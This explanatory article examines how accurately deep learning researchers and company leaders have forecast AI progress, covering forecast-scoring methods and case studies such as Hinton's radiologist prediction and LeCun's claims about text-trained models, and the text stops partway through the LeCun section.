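# How well have deep learning researchers predicted progress in their own field?

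## Who counts as an insider, and how is a prediction scored?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which neural networks learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A neural network is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Deep learning has produced most well-known AI systems since about 2012, including chatbots. The people who build these systems also predict what the systems will be able to do next, in interviews, essays, testimony and surveys. Governments, investors and students choosing a career act on those predictions. Enough of the deadlines have passed to compare the predictions with events.

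Predictions by insiders and outside forecasters can differ by decades. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, expected AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. *Introducing LEAP*, a 2025 post by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that surveys forecasters, includes this alongside similar statements from other company heads. In spring 2026 the institute asked a panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, meaning roughly AI that matches or beats people at nearly all cognitive work. The panel included superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts. Their median answer was 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

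Part of the gap comes from wording. To count as AGI in the institute's question, a commercial system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Amodei named no occupations and no price. The institute also asked about a much narrower event, AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median forecast for that was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among AI experts and 2037 among the public.

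### Insiders and outsiders

An insider is someone who builds deep learning systems, leads an organisation that does, or publishes research on them. The word covers people with quite different information and motives.

Company leaders run AI companies and speak for them in public. They see unreleased models, internal test results and spending plans before almost anyone else. They often use their predictions to raise money, hire staff and lobby governments, so they may have reason to announce a bold date whether or not they believe it. They also have some power to make a prediction come true, by ordering the product or change in working practice it describes.

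Researchers at the laboratories see part of their laboratory's work, usually the results of their own project and those of close colleagues. Confidentiality rules keep much of what they know out of public forecasts, so their predictions are mostly recorded in anonymous surveys. Academic researchers know the methods and have less commercial interest in the outcome, but they usually can't try the strongest systems until public release. Some have spent their careers on one approach, and a forecast can also be a way to promote it. A surveyed researcher is someone who published at a leading AI conference and answered a forecasting questionnaire, and may work at a laboratory or a university.

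Former staff can talk more freely, but their knowledge of unreleased systems becomes outdated, probably within a year or two at the present pace of progress. The best-known is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI, so he is also an example of a borderline case, the policy researcher at a laboratory. Policy researchers work close to unreleased results but don't train the models. They belong with the insiders if insiders forecast better because they see those results, but not if the advantage comes from having built systems and watched them fail. Their salary and shares are a reason to count them as insiders. If a comparison between groups depends on how such people are classified, it is best to run it with them in each group.

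This sorting affects how to interpret surveys of experts. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people in AI policy on the institute's expert panel at its launch in 2025. Economists and policy specialists made up 55% of the experts, while the 20 employees of five leading AI companies made up about 6%, so the panel's "median expert" is well informed but is not a median insider.

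Among outsiders, superforecasters get the most attention. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which made it unclear what "expert" meant. Tetlock went on to score large numbers of forecasters on questions with definite answers, and those who did best became known as superforecasters. Their record comes mostly from geopolitics and economics. We don't yet know whether their skill carries over to AI, and we can only find out by scoring them on questions about AI.

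Outsiders also forecast in groups. A forecasting platform such as Metaculus collects probabilities from many people and combines them into one. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and sells for 30 cents, traders are treating the event as about 30% likely, though fees and the cost of tying up money also affect the price.

### What forecasters predict: benchmarks and time horizons

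Many AI forecasts are about a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that developers use to score their systems. A question like "Will any system pass 60% on this test by December?" has a checkable answer, unlike "Will AI be intelligent?" But a benchmark covers only a narrow range of abilities, and it stops being informative once systems score near the top.

The time horizon is meant to be a more meaningful unit. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks and then runs an AI agent on the same tasks. It fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to how long a task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. The 80% time horizon is defined the same way and is shorter.

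The time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a day of anyone's job. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR timed on them lacked the background knowledge that an employee builds up.

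Equal multiples of a time horizon are also not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the early growth may have been right or wrong for reasons that have little to do with insight. Time horizons also become harder to measure as systems improve. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for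 AI research are getting harder to measure.

### From a sentence to a score

Scoring a prediction requires a claim, a deadline and a probability, and people rarely give all three in interviews. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AGI would "probably get developed" during Donald Trump's second presidential term. That term ends in January 2029, but "probably" could mean anything above 50%, and Altman didn't define AGI in that sentence. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who then led the AI company xAI, gave a probability of about 100% that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, but there is no way to measure the combined intelligence of humanity.

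On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By March she thought the forecast was much too conservative. METR calls its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and her median was higher than that, so scoring even a forecast this careful requires deciding which measurement counts.

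A resolution rule is the set of criteria for deciding whether a predicted event happened, and it should be set before anyone knows the outcome. Small choices in the rule can change how a prediction is scored. In a survey on 2025 progress, forecasters' median guess for OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer-use tasks, was 60%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* first reported the result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. That correction, made months after the forecasts, doubled the forecasters' error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points.

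A precisely defined event can still be hard to observe. The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. This definition is far more precise than "AGI", but no company is likely to face that choice, so somebody will have to judge what the company would have done. Platforms and markets publish their criteria in advance, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, still accuses both of "gaming resolution criteria".

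Sometimes the number is a predicted vote share rather than a probability. The institute's panel predicted what share of its own members would, in 2030, pick a "rapid progress" scenario as the closest match to reality. The average answer was 23%, which the first version of *Introducing LEAP* reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers objected in the comments that a person would write "30%" whether they were 99% or 51% sure of a 30% vote share. The institute corrected the text in November 2025.

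With a claim, a deadline, a probability and a rule in hand, the arithmetic is short. The Brier score is the average squared gap between probability and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ the probability for event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The log score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, here qᵢ:

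log score = −(1/N) × Σ ln(qᵢ)

Lower Brier and log scores are better. (Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* leaves out the log score's minus sign, so higher log scores are better on that site.) Someone who says 50% to everything gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69, which are useful baselines for judging anyone who claims knowledge of the subject.

Both scores are "strictly proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average only by stating exactly what they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) sets out this property in general form. To prove it for the Brier score, suppose someone believes that an event has probability b and announces p. The expected score is b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − b), so the score is lowest, and therefore best, only at p = b. The unsquared gap between p and the outcome lacks this property. Its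 expected value is b + p(1 − 2b), so anyone who believes 60% would do best to announce 100%.

Now take two forecasters who gave 2% and 9% to an event that then happened. (Superforecasters and AI experts stood about that far apart on one AI question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest of 2022.)

| Probability given | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.960 | 3.91 |
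| 9% | 0.828 | 2.41 |
| 50%, for comparison | 0.250 | 0.69 |

Both groups did terribly by the Brier score, and the penalty for 2% is only 16% larger than the penalty for 9%. By the log score it is 62% larger. The log scores differ by 1.50, the natural logarithm of 4.5, because 9% is 4.5 times 2%. It is therefore accurate to report either that the two groups were about equally wrong or that one gave the actual outcome 4.5 times the probability the other did.

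The choice of scoring rule can even reverse a ranking. Imagine ten unlikely events, of which one happens. One forecaster gave each event a 1% chance, and another gave each 20%. The first wins narrowly on the Brier score, 0.098 to 0.100 (lower is better). The second wins by a wide margin on the log score, 0.36 to 0.47, because the log score heavily penalizes giving 1% to something that happens. Strictly proper scores need not rank imperfect forecasters in the same order, as *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) points out, and it recommends that evaluators always include the log score. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) considers the Brier score useful where overconfidence is less dangerous. Metaculus prefers log scores because it cares about rare events with large consequences. Much of what people want to know about AI concerns such events, which is a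 reason to favor the log score. Its drawback is that a single 0% forecast for something that happens makes the average infinite, however good the other forecasts were.

Calibration, a separate property, is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If someone is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. Nicholas Carlini, a machine learning researcher, ran a quiz in which readers gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the answer. On a question about AI's rank in programming contests, a range from 0 to 100 would have been safe, but the readers' ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half of them could be right, whatever the answer. Carlini (2025) noticed this in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, two years before the answer was due.

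Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives a stronger version of this warning. Suppose 30% of a set of events happen. Someone who predicts 30% for every event is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one event from another, and gets a Brier score of 0.21. Someone who predicts 90% for every event that happens and 10% for every event that doesn't is badly calibrated but gets a better score of 0.01.

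For predictions that come with a date but no probability, the delay ratio does some of the work:

delay ratio = time the event took to arrive ÷ time predicted

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, offers the rule of thumb that what the heads of AI companies said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. Dividing the actual time by the predicted time gives a delay ratio of 1 to 3. A ratio below 1 means that the event came sooner than predicted. The measure is crude because being a year late gives a ratio of 2 for a one-year forecast but only 1.05 for a 20-year forecast. It also can't be calculated until the event has happened. If a prediction for five years ahead is unfulfilled after ten, we know only that the ratio will be at least 2.

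### Where the record misleads

Most of the best-known predictions can't be scored directly with the Brier or log formulas because nobody attached a probability to them. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tried to chart predictions by famous people in AI and found that they mostly make no specific predictions and seldom update the ones they do make. A scorer could translate "will" into a probability, but the score would then depend on the number chosen. If the event doesn't happen, reading "will" as 90% gives a Brier score of 0.81, while reading it as 70% gives 0.49. It is safer to record a plain verdict and a delay ratio, and to keep the Brier and log scores for people who stated probabilities.

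Scores can also mislead when most of the predicted dates are still far off. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 41 questions that asked for the date of some AI event. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecasters expected. Even a perfectly calibrated crowd would show this pattern, because the events that have already happened would be mostly the early ones. The six early results are therefore not strong evidence that the crowd was too cautious. A better check, which the post attempts, is to take the probability the crowd gave each question, resolved or not, of resolving by now, add these up, and compare the total with the number that did resolve.

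Scoring related forecasts separately can count one mistake many times. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that the sum of someone's log scores reflects the probability they gave to everything that happened, taken together. But that holds only if the events are independent. Suppose the forecasters who said 2% and 9% give those same probabilities to ten events that all depend on a single breakthrough, and the breakthrough comes. If the events are scored as ten separate successes, the results favour the second forecaster by a factor of 4.5 to the tenth power, or about 3.4 million. Because all ten depend on one breakthrough, the evidence favours that forecaster by a factor of only 4.5. AI forecasts are often correlated in this way. Todd, for example, attributes much of the slowness in his own early forecasts to one doubt, about whether the faster progress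 after 2024 would last.

Small samples make this worse. An early series of AI questions on Metaculus had only 34 resolved questions, too few to draw conclusions about bias by question type, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. A hit rate also means little without knowing how hard the questions were, since anyone can score 100% on easy enough questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* therefore concludes that forecasters can only be ranked against one another on the same questions.

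Lists of famous predictions have the deepest flaw. Readers share the spectacular misses and a few uncanny hits and forget the rest. Suppose insiders made 200 predictions, and a collector found 30 that people still talk about, six true and 24 false. The list's hit rate is 20%. Any of these histories could lie behind it:

| True, of 200 | False, of 200 | Real hit rate | Share of true ones remembered | Share of false ones remembered | Hit rate in the list |
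|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 80 | 60% | 5% | 30% | 20% |
| 40 | 160 | 20% | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| 10 | 190 | 5% | 60% | about 13% | 20% |

The list is identical in all three rows. Nobody can work out the real rate from it without knowing how likely true and false predictions each were to be remembered, and a longer list collected in the same way wouldn't help.

The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a live website that logs "the loudest public predictions about AI", happens to show the same percentage. In August 2026 it reported that one of five settled forecasts had come true, with seven more still open. Its misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code. Each ruling may be worth reading, but the 20% describes only loud predictions that the website chose.

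Scoring forecasters only on cases with extreme outcomes can make a bad forecaster look better than an ideal one. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 cases with two forecasters. One made the best possible use of the available information, and the other had the same information but deliberately added 2.5 to every answer. Their average errors were 0.64 and 2.51 over all cases, but 1.35 and 1.16 over only the largest 5% of outcomes. Similarly, judging people only on the revolutions that did occur rewards those who always predict revolution.

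*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by what people predicted, never by what happened. For example, an evaluator would take everything to which someone gave about a 70% chance and count how much of it came true. This requires the full set of forecasts, including failures that drew little attention, and a probability for each one. Surveys, tournaments and forecasting platforms can supply both. For interview remarks, the closest substitute is to choose the interview before looking at the outcomes and then score every claim in it that gives a date, including the dull ones.

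## When did leading researchers expect too much?

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton made one of the best-remembered predictions about deep learning. It concerned radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans. Hinton was as much of an insider as anyone. He worked for both Google and the University of Toronto at the time, and his work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize. People remember the prediction because it was wrong, so we can't use it to estimate how often researchers are too optimistic. But it is unusually useful for studying how such an error happens, because there are detailed statistics on radiologists and Hinton has since explained what he missed.

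### What Hinton said

At a Toronto conference in late 2016 called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has already run over the edge of the cliff. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because it was "completely obvious" that in five years deep learning was "going to do better than radiologists". He then added that "it might be ten years". A 2017 text from the podcast Data Skeptic quotes these remarks.

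The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, was struck by Hinton's confidence. Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, two other leading AI researchers, were on the stage and did not object. (Their silence is not a forecast, and it would be unfair to score it as one.)

In a June 2026 interview, Hinton recalled that this had been "just a lecture at a hospital" (transcript of *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, 2026). He probably did give such a lecture, since *AI versus MD* (Mukherjee, 2017) quotes him repeating the claim, with both deadlines, and mentioning that it "did not go down too well" at a hospital. But he made the claim at least three times, so the conference remark was not a slip of the tongue.

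Many retellings of the prediction leave out the ten-year deadline. Wachter replaces it with an ellipsis in *Premature Autopsy*, an extract from a 2026 book on AI in medicine. The five-year deadline passed in late 2021 and the ten-year one in late 2026, so it has only just become possible to judge both.

Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the reading of images from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on how many radiologists hospitals would need, which was outside it.

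### Can deep learning read images better than radiologists?

If Hinton meant that deep learning would beat radiologists on some kinds of image in published tests, he was right. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, CheXNet, a model released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. That was about one year into Hinton's five-year deadline, a delay ratio of about 0.2. Companies have since released models that beat radiologists in benchmark tests on hundreds of diseases. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine, which gives Hinton credit on this point.

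Hinton's words more naturally mean that deep learning would be better than radiologists at the whole job of reading scans, which was false in 2021. Mousa reports that even in 2025, most radiology models looked for a single finding in one type of image. Wachter describes a demonstration in which a system found a fracture in one bone of the forearm but missed another an inch away, in a bone it had not learned to check. A radiologist reading an abdominal scan of someone with unexplained weight loss has to consider hundreds of possible diagnoses at once.

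Hinton's claim was probably still false at its ten-year deadline in late 2026, but this is less certain, and a good test of the newest systems could change the verdict. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) gave 50 difficult cases to radiologists and five general-purpose AI models. The radiologists got 79% of the CT scans, 98% of the MRI scans and 89% of the X-rays right, and beat every model on all three. But newer models have since replaced all five. In 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said that they "could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". A reply, AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, denies that AI is ready to do so at any meaningful scale. Both sides have a stake in the question, since hospitals want to save money and AuntMinnie is a news site for the radiology profession. Hinton's claim was also stronger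 than Katz's, because it covered radiologists in general.

### What happened to the occupation

American doctors often train for five or six years in a radiology residency. One who started in 2016 would therefore have qualified at about the time of Hinton's first deadline, and should have found little work if Hinton was right.

Radiologists still have plenty of work. The number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% in ten years, an economist told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Their caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Relative to the population, though, the workforce has grown only modestly, from 11.1 practising radiologists per 100,000 people in 2010 to 11.5 in 2022, according to a Yale study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails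 increase in training positions*.

Training has expanded too. American programmes offered about 1,300 places in diagnostic and interventional radiology in 2022 and about 1,480 in 2026, and they filled about 98% of the 2026 places, according to match results published by AuntMinnie (2026). Interest may be weakening, as the association of radiology programme directors (APDR) reports 15.5% fewer applicants for diagnostic radiology than in 2023. However, about 2,000 applicants are still competing for fewer than 1,300 expected places.

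The number of consultant radiologists also grew in Britain, by 4.3% in a year, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. There were 11 applicants for each first-year training post, up from about four in 2013. The college also says the country has 32% too few consultants. But the college campaigns for more consultants, and the figure depends on its own standard for how many are needed, so the growth and the competition for posts are better evidence.

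Two other numbers in articles about Hinton's mistake deserve less weight. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* mentions that the Mayo Clinic has 55% more radiologists than in 2016, but this is one hospital, where the number of radiologists grew several times as fast as in the country as a whole. The article also mentions a forecast that the supply of radiologists will grow by 26% over 30 years. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* derives a figure like this from the number of training places and the rate at which radiologists leave, so the result would be the same even if AI greatly reduced the need for them.

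The prediction may have made the shortage worse. Wachter writes that in 2020 graduates of US medical schools filled only 41% of the country's radiology residencies, because students thought the career too risky. By 2024 the number choosing diagnostic radiology had nearly doubled. Fear of automation may explain the dip, but students choose specialties for many reasons, and the timing alone doesn't prove it.

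| What Hinton's words could mean | By late 2021 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning beats radiologists on some kinds of image in tests | True, since 2017 | True |
| Deep learning is better at reading the full range of scans | False | Probably false |
| Radiologists no longer read scans | False | False |
| Hospitals don't need newly trained radiologists | False | False |

The third row is Hinton's own paraphrase from 2026. Any predicted change that hasn't happened yet already has a delay ratio of at least 2 against the five-year deadline and at least 1 against the ten-year one. Wachter suspects that radiology jobs may eventually decline over several decades. If that took 30 years, the ratios would be 6 and 3.

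Andrew Ng, a deep learning researcher at Stanford, was more careful. In November 2017, while discussing AI's ability to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays, he wondered whether "radiologists should be worried about their jobs", according to The Economist's *AI, radiology and the future of work*. Applied Radiology's *Rest assured, you are safe from artificial intelligence* quotes an earlier remark, that a radiologist may be in greater danger of replacement than "his own executive assistant". Like Hinton, Ng suggested that radiologists' jobs were at risk, but he never gave a deadline or said they would be replaced, so his remarks can't be scored as false.

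A rival prediction has also been only partly right so far. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist who directs a centre for AI in medicine, answered Hinton nearly a decade ago by saying that radiologists who use AI would replace those who don't. He repeated this to Knowable Magazine in 2026. As he expected, AI hasn't replaced radiologists. But only about half of American radiologists use it, and with so many vacancies there is little sign that the other half are losing their jobs.

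### Why automating the task didn't replace the job

In May 2025, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. His claim that he meant only image analysis is hard to reconcile with his advice to stop training radiologists, which makes sense only if he meant the whole job.

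Hinton spoke more frankly in June 2026, when he called his forecast about radiologists "a bad prediction" and gave two reasons. First, demand for scans is elastic, so doctors order more of them when they become cheaper to read. Second, he hadn't known what most radiologists do. He had based his idea of the job on a former student who didn't much like people and had taken a job that consisted only of interpreting scans.

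A little arithmetic shows how much these two mistakes matter. Suppose reading scans takes a share r of radiologists' time, AI removes a share s of that reading, and the number of scans grows by a fraction g, with the rest of the work growing in step. Then

radiologists needed = (1 − r × s) × (1 + g) × present number

Hinton in effect assumed that r was close to 1 and g was close to 0. If AI then does all the reading, s is 1 and the number of radiologists needed falls to almost zero.

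Real values give a very different answer. r was 48% in the British census and 36% in a 2012 study of three hospitals cited by Mousa. For s, Wachter describes a good result from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 80,000 women, where AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% and AI-assisted screening found 20% more cancers. If r is 48%, s is 44% and g is 25%, the recent growth in American caseloads, the number of radiologists needed falls by about 1%. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from different countries and kinds of work, but it shows how a large saving on one task can leave employment almost unchanged.

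The formula doesn't guarantee that the jobs are safe. If AI did all the reading and demand stayed constant, hospitals would need only 52% as many radiologists. The number of scans would have to rise by 92% to make up for that.

In Britain, 654 consultant radiologists have jobs much like that of Hinton's student, working mainly for teleradiology companies, which report on scans remotely. They should be the most exposed to automation, yet their number has more than doubled in five years. Since r should be high for this group, hospital radiologists' other duties can't be the full explanation. Either demand has grown faster than AI has saved time, or AI hasn't removed much of the reading.

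Mousa reports that a model's accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from hospitals other than the one that supplied its training data. Developers tend to train and test models on clear images with undisputed diagnoses, which leaves out rare and messy cases. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Doctors still have to check the output. In Britain, 58% of radiology departments use AI to help interpret images, but only 13% of those departments say it has reduced their workload, while 15% say it has increased it.

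Hinton could have learned about this gap from earlier software for spotting breast cancer. The software did well in trials in the 1990s, and by 2010 clinicians were using it for about 74% of American mammograms. But researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms from 1998 to 2002 found that clinics with the software performed 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer.

Payment rules, malpractice insurance and regulation are further obstacles. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. Many malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis that software makes alone, because one fault could harm thousands of patients. A company usually needs separate FDA approval for each condition its software detects, which Wachter says can cost more than $1 million.

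People disagree about how much of the error to blame on rules. A reader who commented on Mousa's article thought that regulation and payment explained much more of it than rising demand did, and that occupations without such protection would fare worse. The British figures suggest that weak tools also explain part of the error, but they can't show what would happen if hospitals let doctors stop checking.

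Gans and his co-authors, who are economists, predicted the future of radiologists better than Hinton did. For their book *Prediction Machines*, they looked into what radiologists do and concluded that people would keep several roles, at least in the short and medium term, including choosing which images to take and overruling the machine. They gave no date or probability, so their forecast can't be scored in the same way, and Gans admits he found Hinton's argument compelling at the conference.

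### Where automation came quickly

If these obstacles explain the delay, automation should be faster where they are absent. Content moderation fits this prediction. Machines make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram, according to Mousa. A platform can decide on its own to introduce the software, and no licensed professional has to sign each decision. Most mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, and the company can send hard cases to people. However, these percentages don't measure how many moderators lost their jobs.

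A medical example is a stricter test because the law and the stakes are closer to those of radiology. The FDA allows IDx-DR, a program that screens for eye disease caused by diabetes, to work without a doctor reading the image. The program can be used only for adults not already diagnosed with the disease, and it must reject poor-quality photographs. Full automation was possible because the developer narrowed the task and accepted liability for errors when a clinic follows the instructions.

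Rising demand can protect jobs even when a technology spreads quickly and works well. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 98% more productive at CT within a year. Mousa found no layoffs from the change. The rate of imaging among insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

Hinton now applies the same reasoning to other occupations. In the June 2026 interview he said that demand for call centres is not very elastic and that AI "will replace all" the people who work there. The interviewer objected that when AI takes the simple calls, companies let their staff spend longer on the difficult ones. Hinton corrects one mistake in his old forecast by considering elasticity, but he still assumes that the job consists of a single task, and this time he gives no deadline.

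## When did leading researchers expect too little?

Hinton expected too much of AI mainly because he misunderstood what radiologists do. Most of the leading researchers who expected too little were wrong about their own subject, deep learning. They usually gave technical reasons, so we can check where their reasoning went wrong.

### Understanding a photograph

In October 2012 Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student in computer vision and later a researcher at OpenAI, wrote about a photograph of Barack Obama. A man is weighing himself and hasn't noticed that Obama has a foot on the scale behind him. Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, listed what a viewer must work out to get the joke. Some of the people are reflections in mirrors. A scale measures force, so Obama's foot makes the reading too high. The man can't see the foot, and the onlookers are laughing at a confusion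 that he hasn't felt yet. (People get such things wrong too. Karpathy thought the scene was a hallway, but Eversberg (2024), in *Revisiting Karpathy’s “State of Computer Vision and AI”*, identifies it as a locker room at the University of Texas.)

Karpathy concluded that the field was "really, really far away" from a computer that could understand the Obama photograph as a person does. About 11 years later, in September 2023, *The Dawn of LMMs*, by Yang, Li and colleagues, explored the abilities of GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. Given pictures in the wrong order, the model identified which event came first and predicted what would happen next, according to *GPT-4 Opens Its Eyes*. Yang, Li and colleagues published good and bad examples without success rates, so their study shows that the model could sometimes do this but not how reliably. The Obama photograph is a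 poor test of later models, because Karpathy's essay explains the joke in full and may be in their training data.

Training on text alone had already given models some of the reasoning about other minds that Karpathy found daunting. *Sparks of AGI and What are World Models* describes a test in which someone moves a file without Alice knowing. The testers invented the situation so that no model could have memorised the answer. GPT-4 and ChatGPT correctly answered that Alice would look in the original folder, while an earlier OpenAI model chose the new one.

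Karpathy gave no date, so whether he expected too little depends on how long he meant by "really, really far away." If he meant ten years and GPT-4V counts as the arrival, he was about right, with a delay ratio of 1.1. If he meant 30 years, he was too pessimistic, with a ratio below 0.4.

His reasons are easier to judge. Karpathy knew the argument that much more data and a few improvements in training would be enough, and he rejected it. He thought crucial pieces were missing and that computers might also need a body with which to explore the world for years. GPT-4V had no body. It learned from text and images, using the transformer, a type of neural network invented after 2012. Karpathy was therefore right that something was missing, but he was probably wrong about what it was. People had already written a great deal about how scales work and how they feel about their weight, and a model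 could learn from that writing.

He was also right that finding suitable data would be as important as finding a suitable algorithm. A few years later, Karpathy recalled in *The Field of Computer Vision Has Changed So Much* that researchers had divided AI into separate fields, such as vision, language and control, because the whole problem was so hard. GPT-4V succeeded by recombining vision and language.

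### The pushed table

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, made a stronger claim in 2022, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, he said everyone knows that an object on a table will move if you push the table, but he believed that no text in the world explains this. He concluded that a model trained on text, even a future "GPT 5000", was "never going to learn about this".

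Chatbots trained on text could answer the question within about a year. LeCun had said "never", so his prediction was wrong whatever deadline is used to judge it.

LeCun claimed that no text states what happens to the object. That is doubtful, and it certainly stopped being true once a transcript of the interview was published, so his exact question is no longer a clean test. His argument also assumed, without saying so, that a model can learn only what some text states, and this was the more serious mistake. Stories mention cups on trays, luggage on carts and plates on tables in moving trains. A model that has to predict the next word in millions of such passages does better if it learns the pattern they share, even if nobody ever wrote it down as a rule.

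LeCun seems to have expected too little because he doubted the data rather than the method. In the same interview, he called training by filling in missing words "incredibly successful" for language, and he thought that filling in blanks of some kind was the best available route to intelligence. But he argued that text contains only a tiny part of what we need to know about the world.

LeCun has since compared the amount of data in text and in vision. All the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read, and a four-year-old has taken in about as much through the eyes alone, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. For a child who is awake 12 hours a day, that is about 1.6 megabytes per second. Much of it is nearly identical from one moment to the next, and LeCun concedes that it is redundant.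 The comparison shows that children get a great deal of data, but it doesn't show that text lacks any particular fact, because the people who wrote the text had already seen the world themselves.

Also in 2022, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", however long the training lasts. Marcus quotes the sentence in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?* and complains that others had made the point earlier. The prediction may never get a fair test, since the leading companies now train their models on images as well.

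### A deadline in 2028

In a talk at Northeastern University in May 2023, LeCun predicted that in five years "no one in their right mind" would use autoregressive language models, according to the notes in *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023). These models, which include those behind ChatGPT, produce an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on all the earlier ones.

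His main reason was that errors accumulate. Suppose each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and a model can never get back on course. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still right at the end is then

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004% of the time. LeCun thought the current architecture couldn't fix this.

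The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the model never recovering from a mistake. If it corrects a share c of its errors, e becomes e × (1 − c). With c at 95%, the 1,000-token answer is right 61% of the time. Accuracy still falls exponentially with length, but slowly enough for the model to be useful.

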